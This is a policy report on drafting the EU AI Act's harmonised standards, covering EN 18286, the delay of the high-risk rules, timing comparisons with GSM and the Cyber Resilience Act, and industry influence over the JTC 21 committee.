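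EN 18286 was probably one of the easier standards to finish. Its enquiry draft has no normative references, which are other documents that a user must follow to apply a standard. It could require a provider to have a data management strategy before anyone had agreed on what counts as good data. The draft still borrows several definitions, including those of risk and harm, from the unfinished standard on risk management. The quick progress of EN 18286 after October 2025 is therefore weak evidence about how soon the drafts on data and bias will be ready.

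### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, in 2023, before the EU had finished the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC put it out for enquiry in November 2025 with the aim of adopting it unchanged as a European standard.

According to ETUC's newsletter, a separate text was written because ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover all of the Act's quality management requirements. The definition of quality in EN 18286 helps explain the gap. A company can run a well-organised management system around its own goals and still leave out something the Act requires. EN 18286 starts from the legal duties, such as monitoring products on the market and reporting serious incidents.

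Companies that already use ISO/IEC 42001 can keep much of their work. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 includes a table that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can see what is missing. But an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited harmonised standard.

### Which requirement the presumption covers

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a clearer way to show conformity with the Act, "especially Article 17", which contains the quality management duty. But Article 40(1), read literally, does not extend the presumption of conformity to Article 17, because that article is outside Section 2.

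The European Commission's revised request follows the narrower wording, with a recital that limits the presumption for high-risk systems to Articles 9 to 15. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 similarly defines the essential requirements as those in Section 2 and lists compliance with the quality management duty separately.

EU legislators did not change Article 40(1) in the Digital Omnibus, but they assumed a wider presumption of conformity when they added a paragraph to Article 40(2). The Commission seems to share that assumption, since it later cited EN 18286.

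Even on the narrow reading, citing EN 18286, the quality management standard, could give a presumption of conformity with whatever part of the technical documentation requirement its annex lists. That requirement is in Section 2, and the Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to cover it mainly through the quality management standard. If an authority ever took the narrow reading, a provider claiming a presumption for Article 17 itself would have to rely on the evident intention of the legislators and the Commission.

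### The other nine subjects

The Commission's request covers ten subjects, and EN 18286 deals with one of them. ETUC's newsletter of December 2025 is the most detailed public account of the other nine and gives planned dates for several drafts. None of these drafts had become a published standard by July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité. The table compares the two sources.

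| Subject | Position in December 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Working group reviewing over 400 requests to reconsider points in the draft | In development as prEN 18228 |
| Datasets, including bias | Working drafts expected by early 2026; dataset group short of contributions | In development as prEN 18284 (datasets) and prEN 18283 (bias) |
| Logging | Joint draft with transparency and human oversight; enquiry planned for 23 January | In development as prEN 18229-1 |
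| Transparency | In the same joint draft | In development as prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | In the same joint draft | In development as prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | Joint draft with robustness; enquiry planned for 11 February | Joint draft not listed; prEN 18281 on computer vision in development |
| Robustness | In the same joint draft as accuracy | Joint draft not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Redrafting after the Commission's review | In development as prEN 18282 |
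| Conformity assessment | Editorial team restarted; enquiry planned by February | In development as prEN 18285 |

The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard. "In development" can describe anything from an early working draft to a text that has been through public enquiry, so the drafts may have moved at very different speeds.

Risk management appears to have advanced furthest. While EN 18286 was in enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* described the risk management draft as likely to follow soon. The German standards body, DIN, published an edition of the draft dated June 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026), which suggests that it reached public comment around then. DIN now marks the edition as withdrawn, which could mean that the draft ran into trouble or simply that the consultation ended.

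The status of accuracy and robustness is the least clear. An earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité lists them as the second part of the trustworthiness framework, but the July 2026 version lists transparency there instead. The July list covers only major projects, so the committee may have moved the material to another draft. ISO and IEC also have work on measuring performance and on the robustness of neural networks, but neither is a cited harmonised standard.

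Logging has an international counterpart too, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still in development in July 2026. JTC 21 had planned a guide to how all the standards fit together, partly to help companies prepare if the standards were late. It expected to put the guide out for enquiry in early 2026, but the guide was still in development that July.

On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament still described every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development. CEN and CENELEC had hoped to have the key standards available in the fourth quarter, which had begun three weeks earlier. Any standard they publish before the end of December would still need the Commission's final review.

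### How the high-risk rules came to move

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The rules for uses such as hiring would apply six months after the Commission decided that adequate support was available, and those for AI in regulated products after twelve months. Even without such a decision, the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

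Parliament and the Council dropped the link and kept the final dates. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed the rules for hiring tools and similar systems by sixteen months, and those for AI in regulated products by twelve.

Recital 40 of the European Union's amending law refers to the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" and to the late establishment of national authorities. JTC 21 was late with the standards, but public institutions were also late, since the Commission is responsible for common specifications and much of the guidance, and member states appoint the authorities.

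The Commission's original idea was more flexible, because the rules could have applied before December 2027 if the standards had been ready early. But companies would not have known the date in advance, and anyone who benefited from delay would have had another reason to slow down the committee, at least until the final date. Fixed dates make planning easier and weaken this incentive, if companies believe that legislators won't move the dates again.

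In practice the difference may have been small. Under the original proposal, the hiring rules could have been brought forward only if the Commission found the available support adequate before June 2027. With one standard cited by late 2026, that was possible but hardly certain.

### The case for and against more time

The legislators argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably. By 2 August 2026 the Commission had cited no standards under the Act. The Ghent company would have had to design its own approach to every requirement and perhaps revise it when the standards arrived. National authorities might have interpreted the same general duty differently, and they might not have been ready to interpret it at all.

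Providers of biometric systems faced a more serious problem. With no cited standards or common specifications, they would all have needed a notified body, and the system for designating those bodies was also late. Without the postponement, some companies would have been unable to complete the required assessment even if they were willing.

Banks also welcomed the later date, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, although the duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot still applied from August. Their support shows that the delay relieved companies of a real burden, but it is little evidence of whether the delay was good for the people whose loan applications the banks' systems assess.

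Some critics of the changes consider the Act itself too demanding. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that Brussels has only gained time. On this view, the Act's main faults are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, which a later date does not correct.

People who want stronger protection can object for the opposite reason. A job applicant harmed by a biased tool in early 2027 will not be protected by the Act's high-risk requirements, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. In principle the EU could have applied the requirements in 2026 without standards and had authorities focus on companies that had made no serious effort. That would have required authorities able to judge this, and many were not yet in place.

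The delay will also have effects after 2027. Under the European Union's transitional rules, a type of high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. A later date lets more systems qualify for this exemption. This may matter little for software that changes significantly every few months, but more for systems that stay the same for years.

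The sixteen-month delay leaves less time to finish the standards than it seems to. EN 18286 took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027, and companies would have no time to adapt before the rules applied. Skipping the formal vote could save some months, but disagreement over a subject such as bias could easily add as many.

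The legislators set the Commission deadlines for some of the other help. It must publish guidelines for AI in regulated products by 1 August 2027 and a voluntary template for monitoring products on the market by 2 September 2027. For the standards, they asked only that the Commission ensure that support is in place "in due time" (recital 40).

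## How long each process took, measured the same way

GSM took longer than its reputation suggests. The GSM group began in 1982, and general commercial service didn't start until 1992. JTC 21 finished its first harmonised standard about five years after its founding. The AI standards may not have taken longer than GSM, but their lateness helped push the EU into changing a law, while GSM's delays had no comparable effect.

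### Matching intervals

The table counts months between similar events in the two cases. *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (Hillebrand, 2007) gives the outline for GSM. For AI, the original deadline of 30 April 2025 comes from the European Commission's *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), the German text of the first standardisation request. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the dates of adoption and citation.

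| Start | End | GSM | AI (EN 18286) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee founded (June 1982; June 2021) | Finished text (phase 1 frozen, January 1990; EN 18286 adopted, July 2026) | 91 months | 61 months |
| Committee founded | Ready to use (first approved phone, May 1992; citation, October 2026) | 119 months | 64 months |
| Legal act (directive, June 1987; first request, May 2023) | Finished text | 31 months | 38 months |
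| Legal act | Ready to use | 59 months | 41 months |
| Main question settled (radio system, May 1987; AI Act adopted, June 2024) | Finished text | 32 months | 25 months |
| Target date (launch, July 1991; delivery, April 2025) | First approved phone; EN 18286 adopted | 11 months late | 14 months late |

The "ready to use" milestones are the least comparable. An approved phone let a customer make calls, whereas citation of a standard lets a company claim a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers.

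The AI standard reached a finished text 30 months sooner than GSM, counting from the founding of each committee. GSM was seven months quicker if the count starts with the legal act, meaning the directive for GSM and the request for the AI standard. But that count omits the 59 months the GSM group had already spent reaching its choice of radio system. It also includes a year in which the AI drafters didn't know the final requirements, because legislators were still negotiating the Act. If both counts start when the main question was settled, the AI standard was seven months quicker.

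Other starting points make the process look even slower or faster. The European Commission consulted on a draft of the request in December 2022, 43 months before EN 18286 was adopted. The replacement request came in June 2025, less than 13 months before adoption, but most of the drafting must have been done by then.

GSM does look fast when measured by the time to a usable specification. Its engineers had specifications good enough for tenders by spring 1988, less than a year after the directive, and manufacturers won contracts based on them that autumn. The nearest AI equivalent is the enquiry draft of EN 18286, which companies could read 29 months after the request. They could use it to prepare, but it had no legal effect and nobody placed an order because of it.

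### One standard and a complete system

The GSM column ends with Phase 1, about 5,000 pages of specifications for a complete mobile network, from the phone to the switching centre. The AI column ends with one standard, EN 18286, which covers one of the ten subjects in the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC calls it "one of the first building blocks".

The 38 months covers only the first standard to be finished, so it understates how long the full set will take. In early December 2026, 42 months after the request, the other nine subjects were still outstanding. If the Commission cites the last standard on 2 December 2027, the day the rules for hiring tools start to apply, the set will have taken 54 months from the request, compared with 31 for GSM from the directive. Counted from the founding of each committee, the set will have taken 78 months, compared with 91 for GSM.

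Page counts and subject counts are poor measures of difficulty. The GSM engineers had to find out whether digital radio would work well enough to sell, so they built and tested prototypes. JTC 21 can borrow from existing international standards, but it has to agree on questions such as how much testing for bias is enough, which laboratory trials like those held in Paris for GSM could not settle.

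### What was waiting for the standard

GSM was 11 months late and the first AI standard was 14 months late. The order of events explains much of why the delays had different consequences.

Four governments confirmed GSM's main technical choice on 19 May 1987, 37 days before the Council adopted the directive. When phones arrived late, operators lost revenue, but no company had a legal duty it couldn't work out how to meet.

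The AI Act set the duties and the date they would apply before any of the standards existed. Legislators adopted it in June 2024 and gave providers of most high-risk systems until August 2026, a little under 26 months. When the standards were late, companies faced a law without its technical detail, and legislators had to either enforce it that way or move the date.

GSM might have ended the same way under a similar law. If the Council had ordered operators in 1982 to open a digital service within five years, the deadline would have arrived in 1987, just as the engineers were settling on a radio system. Ministers would probably have postponed the deadline, and people might now cite GSM as an example of European delay.

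The Commission tried to give the AI drafters a head start. In its first request, it said that work had to begin early to prepare the technical environment for the Act, and warned from experience that deadlines might need to change. In April 2025, two weeks before the original deadline, CEN-CENELEC said that the work would probably run into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). Two months later, the Commission nevertheless set a new deadline of 31 August 2025.

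Writing the standards first would also have caused problems. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, came out before the Act was final, and in May 2024 the Commission's AI Office indicated that it did not fully match the final text, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers can choose a radio system without knowing what a future directive will say, but they can't write a standard that gives a presumption of conformity with a law until they know what the law requires.

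Lawmakers also have a reason not to wait for standards. A biased hiring tool can harm applicants before any committee has agreed how to test it, whereas Europe's lack of a digital phone network in 1985 did not cause discrimination.

### The usual pace

On 24 March 2026 the European Parliament's internal market committee heard that a European standard takes eight years on average. CEN-CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) disputes this, citing 6.1 years from the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the standardisation rules.

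The 6.1 years appear to start when the Commission begins drafting the standardisation request. Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, counts them this way, and the breakdown in CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity* includes 1.7 years for preparing and adopting the request. CEN-CENELEC nevertheless describes the period as running from the request to citation, which would make the 41 months for EN 18286 look remarkably fast.

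A fair comparison therefore has to include the Commission's preparation. For AI, the earliest public sign of that preparation is an entry in the Commission's February 2022 work programme, so the AI figures below start then, although officials may have started earlier.

| Phase | Average, 2024 data | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| Drafting | 3.1 years (4.4 if based on ISO or IEC work) | 3.1 years |
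| From finished standard to citation | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |
| Whole process | 6.1 years | 4.7 years |

The averages don't add up exactly, because the drafting times are CEN and CENELEC's own data and the rest come from the Commission. Even so, EN 18286 took an ordinary amount of time to draft, and the Commission cited it unusually quickly.

The deadline was unusually short. The first request gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months to draft standards on ten subjects. Harmonised standards written from scratch take 37 months on average, and European standards that don't support a law take 31. A committee working at normal speed would have missed the deadline by more than a year, as JTC 21 did. The short deadline doesn't fully excuse the committee, because work on the other nine subjects has now passed the 37-month average too.

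CEN and CENELEC blame much of the usual delay on the extra procedures for harmonised standards, such as reviews by the Commission's consultants. Their data support this better for texts based on ISO or IEC work, where harmonised standards take 21 months longer to draft than ordinary ones. For texts written from scratch, the gap is only about six months, so most of the three years is spent on the drafting itself. The two bodies had a stake in this explanation, because the Commission was preparing to rewrite the rules they work under.

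### A current comparison: the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, such as routers, browsers and connected door locks. It was adopted on 23 October 2024, and the Commission requested standards for it on 3 February 2025. The first standard appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That was 21 months after the request, compared with 38 months for EN 18286.

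However, both processes took 25 months when counted from the adoption of each law. The AI drafters' extra year of work on an unfinished law seems to have gained them little. These two cases suggest that a committee makes most of its progress once the legal text is final, though they can't prove that early requests are useless.

The cybersecurity drafters had some advantages. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 3.2.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) refers to a "large body of existing international standards", which the Commission's research centre and the EU's cybersecurity agency had already mapped. The general standards it requests provide a framework for those on particular products. It also sets separate deadlines for its 41 entries, whereas the AI request set a single date for everything.

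The first cybersecurity standard is also a general one. Its two parts are a vocabulary and a set of principles, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. More than 30 other standards are still in progress, including the detailed ones for particular products. The timetable had also slipped slightly. In July 2026 a draft amendment proposed postponing two deadlines by two months, to the end of October and the end of December, according to the guide cyberresilienceact.eu (2026).

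Most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027 (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Like JTC 21, the cybersecurity committees are short of time, with about a year left and most of their standards unfinished. If legislators postpone this law too, the AI delay will be harder to blame on JTC 21 alone.

### The plan to cut six years to four

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation. It estimates the changes would cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would set clearer deadlines and allow more use of specifications written outside the European bodies. Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work, and companies could use interim documents to support conformity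 while a full standard was being prepared. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal.

Ashton's *European product act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament written before the proposal, reports that Orgalim wants a binding limit of 9 to 12 months for preparing a request. The Commission has already cut its citation time to 0.7 years. With both in place, the four-year target would leave 2.3 to 2.6 years for drafting. That is no longer than CEN and CENELEC need for ordinary standards, which don't have to satisfy a law. Faster paperwork in Brussels would help, but committees would also have to write faster, or companies would have to rely on the interim documents.

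Industry groups want standards to be produced faster but oppose some of the ways to do it. Orgalim would save time by removing translation periods and shortening votes. It opposes recognising more European standards organisations because this would spread already scarce experts across more bodies. The proposal would let other organisations contribute to technical work without recognising them as European standards organisations, but the same experts might still have to cover more meetings. Orgalim and the employers' federation BusinessEurope also worry about the proposal to write free public access to standards into law, because international standards are under copyright.

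SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), published in December with two other associations, welcomes the proposal's aims but calls for stronger representation of small and medium-sized companies. A shorter comment period is a minor inconvenience for a manufacturer with a standards department, but it could keep the company in Ghent from commenting at all, because the person who would read the draft there may also be the person who writes the software.

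*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open source, lists poor adaptation to fast-moving technologies, "particularly software", among the weaknesses of the current rules.

### A slow process and a fast technology

Even four years is a long time in AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and uses the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is now 27 hours for the best public models, measured on a newer and harder set of tasks.

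At that pace, there would be four doublings, a sixteenfold increase, in the 14 months by which EN 18286 missed its original deadline, and thirteen doublings in four years. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it suggests that cutting the time from six years to four does little to close the gap.

A program that ranks CVs may change much less than the strongest models, which METR tests on long tasks, but the Ghent company could replace the model inside its product in an afternoon. If the new version also wrote to applicants, asked follow-up questions and rejected the weakest, a test that compares shortlisting rates for men and women would still catch some discrimination. It would miss a tool that asked women harder questions and then scored the answers fairly. Requiring a recruiter to review the ranking would also protect fewer people if the tool had already rejected half of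 the applicants.

Defenders of the current approach can reply that a management-process standard goes out of date more slowly than a technical test. The duties in EN 18286 don't depend on which model a product uses, and the clauses on changes should make the company reconsider its tests when it installs a new model. ISO/IEC 42001 offers some support for this view, because the AI Office objected to its fit with the Act, not to outdated technology.

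The drawback of this durability is that a process standard specifies less about the product. Suppose the Ghent company tests for differences between men and women using 200 CVs, while a competitor uses 20,000 and also checks age and disability. Both products could meet a purely procedural standard, provided each company had justified and recorded its choice. An authority would have to judge each justification separately, and applicants and employers couldn't compare the two products.

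An outdated test is easier to notice than an outdated procedure, because anyone can point to the systems the test no longer fits. A company can follow an outdated procedure for years and still have all its paperwork in order.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) allows specifications based on technology, process or methodology. JTC 21 could therefore put the lasting procedures in one standard and the tests in another that it revises more often, much as the GSM engineers kept the radio system and added yearly releases. But the Commission would have to cite each revision. Citation took three months for EN 18286, which would be tolerable for a yearly revision. The enquiry and the formal vote took more than seven months, so most of the time saved would have to come from these steps, which let outsiders object.

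## Who wrote the standards and what they stood to gain

The public enquiry and the formal vote let outsiders object to a draft, but only after others have written it. Most of the people who wrote GSM, and many of those writing the AI standards, have worked for organisations with money at stake. The kind of stake matters, as does whether anyone else involved in the drafting had the opposite one.

### The operators would buy what they specified

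Operators from 13 countries signed the GSM memorandum. Most were state monopolies, and all of them expected to buy the equipment the standard described, so if they accepted an unreliable design, they would have to run a network on it.

After the work moved to ETSI, manufacturers were full members alongside the operators. Iversen (2001), in *Patenting and Voluntary Standards*, reports that these included companies headquartered outside Europe, such as Motorola, and that representatives of manufacturers and operators did most of the writing. A manufacturer would normally prefer a design that only it can supply, but with GSM it had to persuade buyers who wanted a choice of suppliers. Iversen says the drafters deliberately made GSM over-detailed, partly so that new companies could build it without much difficulty.

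Phone customers had no seat of their own in CEPT, whose members were postal and telecommunications administrations. Customers depended on the operators' wish to sell calls, which is weak protection when the operator is a monopoly that can pass its costs on to them. That protection became stronger when governments licensed competing operators.

### The dispute over GSM patents

A company could read the whole GSM standard and still not be free to build a phone, because other companies had patented some of the techniques in it. A patent lets its owner forbid others to use an invention or charge them for it. A patent is "essential" if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2000), in *Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure*, report that GSM's designers paid a lot of attention to patents, mainly because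 a single patent owner might hamper or block the standard. The finished standard still contained many essential patents.

The operators tried to deal with this in 1988, while preparing their first orders. Because they were buying at the same time, they could put similar terms to every supplier. They wanted suppliers to license essential patents without royalties, and to protect the operators if another patent owner made a claim.

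Iversen dates the start of the conflict to Motorola's refusal of the operators' terms. Motorola, an American company, had patented its research more systematically than most European manufacturers, which were used to working closely with their national operator and had seen less need for patents. Free licences would therefore have cost Motorola more than its rivals. The operators had little to threaten it with, because even if they refused to buy Motorola's equipment, the other suppliers would still have needed licences to its patents.

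Motorola instead exchanged licences with a few large competitors: Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel. In a cross-licence, each company lets the other use its patents, so they pay each other little or nothing. A company without essential patents has nothing to exchange. If ten patent owners each charged it 2% of the price of a phone, it would pay 20%. Japanese manufacturers, which had done well with analogue phones, were among those at a disadvantage. The companies that cross-licensed dominated the early GSM market, though most of them were large enough to have done well anyway.

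ETSI then tried to write a general rule. Its first policy, adopted in 1993, would have required members to license their essential patents unless they declared an exception within a fixed period. Large manufacturers objected, and an American industry association complained to the European Commission. In November 1994, ETSI replaced the policy with a milder one, which asks members to disclose essential patents and to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If an owner refuses, ETSI looks for another technical solution or stops work on that part of the standard. The policy doesn't set a price, so companies still argue over what is fair. *The limits to IPR standardization policies as evidenced by strategic patenting*, a study of the third-generation system UMTS, describes that system's patent policy as a response to the problems with GSM.

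GSM's drafters therefore had a second way to profit. They gained if the standard succeeded, and some gained more if it included their own inventions. This gave those drafters a reason to add patented features, but they still needed the phones to work.

### How a country gets its vote in JTC 21

Suppose the software company in Ghent wants a say in the bias standard. One of its engineers joins the Belgian standards body and asks to sit on its "mirror committee", the AI committee that follows the work of JTC 21. The Belgian body can then nominate the engineer to one of JTC 21's working groups, where experts speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations make the strategic decisions and vote on drafts, and they must present the position their mirror committee has agreed.

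A multinational can do this in every country where it has a branch. *Bias baked in* (2025) is a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates corporate lobbying. In it, an anonymous expert describes people from seven countries supporting the same point in a meeting and adds that "they all have the same line manager". The report also says that Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must keep to the agreed national position, but usually has the time and standing to influence it.

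Experts or their employers generally pay for their time, travel and hotels, and national bodies charge membership fees. The EU pays part of the cost for some experts. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) mentions grants to recruit people from universities, small firms and societal organisations, as well as StandICT.eu, which funds experts in need. The membership fee is trivial for Microsoft, while the main burden for the company in Ghent would be losing an engineer for several days a month.

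### Counting the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and the committee's secretariat did not answer when Corporate Europe Observatory asked for one. The group's researchers therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21 in their profiles, and added others who were named as members in colleagues' posts or on conference pages. They found 143 people.

| Group | People identified | Share |
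|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the groups the report counts. The report's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies.

More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American ones. They made up 9% of everyone identified, roughly the same share as civil society. The report's claim that Big Tech dominates the committee therefore rests less on the count than on its interviews about who has time to write, who coordinates across delegations and whom the consultants represent.

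The researchers could not confirm every membership. The European Commission, which can see the register, told them it listed more than 200 experts. If it listed exactly 200 and none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy, companies and consultancies would account for 39% of the members. If all 57 did, the share would be 68%. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to assume that some kinds of member report themselves more than others, but consultants have more reason to do so than civil servants, because advertising a seat on the committee can win them clients.

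The figures for national committees are more reliable, because a few standards bodies publish their members. According to Kroet's (2025) summary in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, corporate interests had 56% of the experts in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These three countries may not be typical, but national committees help decide how their countries vote, so their make-up matters at least as much as JTC 21's.

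Even an accurate headcount would show little about who does the work. An officer in one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the standards and at most five write them.

### The official replies

The European Commission answered the campaigners in January 2025. It acknowledged that most participants still came from industry and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It also said that far more experts on fundamental rights, consumers and workers were taking part than for other product safety laws.

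JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded to Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, and that many stakeholders prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements. CEN and CENELEC later supplied a statement on transparency for an official inquiry, but it covers their rules and publicity and does not give the count.

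In March 2025 a JTC 21 task group sent the members a questionnaire. The European Commission later said in a reply that the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This seems to contradict both the campaigners' count and the Commission's statement in January.

The categories may explain much of the difference. If the 24 consultants in the campaigners' sample had described themselves as independents, the corporate share would have been 38% and everyone else's 62%. Neither label shows whose interests a consultant represents, because consultants don't have to name their clients publicly. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how the groups were defined or how many members answered.

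### What 23 organisations said

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, with between 5 and about 4,000 employees. The organisations included the model developer Mistral, the defence company Helsing, and firms in healthcare, finance, law and manufacturing.

Only a small fraction of the companies took an active part in writing standards. Most of the small and medium-sized ones said they were involved "rarely" or "irregularly" because they lacked staff and knowledge, and several thought the process favoured large corporations. Some were interested in joining if they had help, such as working groups designed for start-ups or a shared representative.

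Providers expected compliance to require about €100,000 a year for dedicated staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company put the cost of certification above €200,000, and legal technology companies reported costs of €200,000 to €300,000 a year. A firm the size of the one in Ghent might have to choose between hiring a compliance officer and hiring another engineer.

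Most of the companies considered the original date of August 2026 impractical. They thought a single standard typically takes twelve months to put into practice, and gave the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 as an example. Companies already under strict rules were less concerned. One healthcare provider expected an easier transition than newly regulated firms would have, because it already had suitable procedures for handling data.

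These interviews help explain why small firms stay away, but they are weaker evidence of what compliance will cost. The companies gave their estimates before any of the requested standards was finished, and firms facing a new law have a reason to stress its expense. The paper rarely gives the number behind words such as "most". The interviewees included no job applicants, patients or other people whom the systems assess.

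The authors have interests too. Kilian runs CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and sits on the board of the German AI association. Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Jäck works for an institute linked to a venture capital firm. A testing company can profit from strict standards, while an industry association usually wants lighter ones, so it isn't obvious which way these ties would bias the findings. The paper does exaggerate the possible fines. It gives a maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover, but that ceiling is for banned practices. The maximum for breaching the duties on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3%.

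### Unions and consumer groups

EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of groups that companies may overlook. ANEC represents consumers, ETUC workers, ECOS environmental interests and SBS small businesses. They can speak in meetings and comment on drafts but cannot vote.

According to the European Commission, the EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of every kind, ECOS €833,000, ETUC €366,000 and SBS €1.65 million. The Commission's own evaluation found that this funding mostly offsets the four organisations' costs. But ETUC's grant for all its standards work is not much more than some of the legal technology companies in Kilian's study reported spending on compliance in a year. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings and gathering members' views is a full-time job.

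An expert from another non-profit organisation needed nine months to get access to documents, and then faced colleagues who had worked on standards for twenty years. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that some of the texts JTC 21 uses come from ISO and IEC, where the four organisations have no automatic right to take part. She said they would have to double their resources to follow a subject at both levels.

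The pressure to finish has made this harder. According to ETUC, the timetable presented to JTC 21 in November 2025 set strict time limits for resolving comments. A company with a different expert for each draft can meet those limits more easily than a union with one expert for all of them.

These groups still have some influence. SBS, which represents small businesses, leads Working Group 2. That group is responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and it produced EN 18286, the first finished standard. ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC chairs the task group on inclusiveness, which it proposed with SBS and which sent out the questionnaire on membership. Campaigners told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the drafts through argument, because working groups decide by consensus. They were less sure what would happen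 when national delegations voted.

### A fight over an existing standard

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is a test of the claim that large companies get what they want. An expert who worked on it told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard to use the standard for the AI Act's quality management duty. These companies had helped write the standard, and a Microsoft employee had edited it at ISO and IEC and was also its editor at JTC 21.

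Adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for the Act would have saved work for companies that already followed it. They would also have kept its definition of risk, which covers risk to the organisation. The expert warned that under that definition a company could weigh harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profit. The Act covers risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the European Commission decided the international standard was unsuitable.

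The companies lost the argument, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286, but according to Corporate Europe Observatory the dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year. Some of the people it interviewed suspected that large companies delay JTC 21 deliberately because they prefer to keep the work at the global level. That would fit the theory that companies benefit from delay when a standard brings costly duties. But the companies may also have sincerely seen no need for another text after spending years on one. The outcome shows that a strong industry presence does not always decide a standard's content, at least when the Commission has a clear objection.

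### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of Working Group 2. On 16 July the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in the EU institutions. The Commission replied to the request in August, saying it did not hold such documents.

The complaint relied on the Court of Justice's rulings that cited harmonised standards are part of EU law. If private committees are writing law, the group argued, the Commission must make sure that they do so openly. It wanted the Commission to:

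- publish the affiliations of the experts
- make consultants declare their clients
- publish minutes and working documents
- improve the balance of interests on the committee

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, she asked the Commission detailed questions and requested documents to inspect.

In its answer, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting closely. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. However, the Commission said it could not interfere with technical choices that complied with the law.

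The Commission resisted most of the demands for openness. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the Court's ruling on public access did not extend to drafts or minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Commission said it could not see who employed the experts, because the internal platform lists only the national body that appointed each of them. CEN and CENELEC pointed to their public website and their newsletter on inclusiveness, which had about 500 subscribers. But in that newsletter, which they produce with ETUC, they tell readers that current projects are confidential and refer them to their national standards body.

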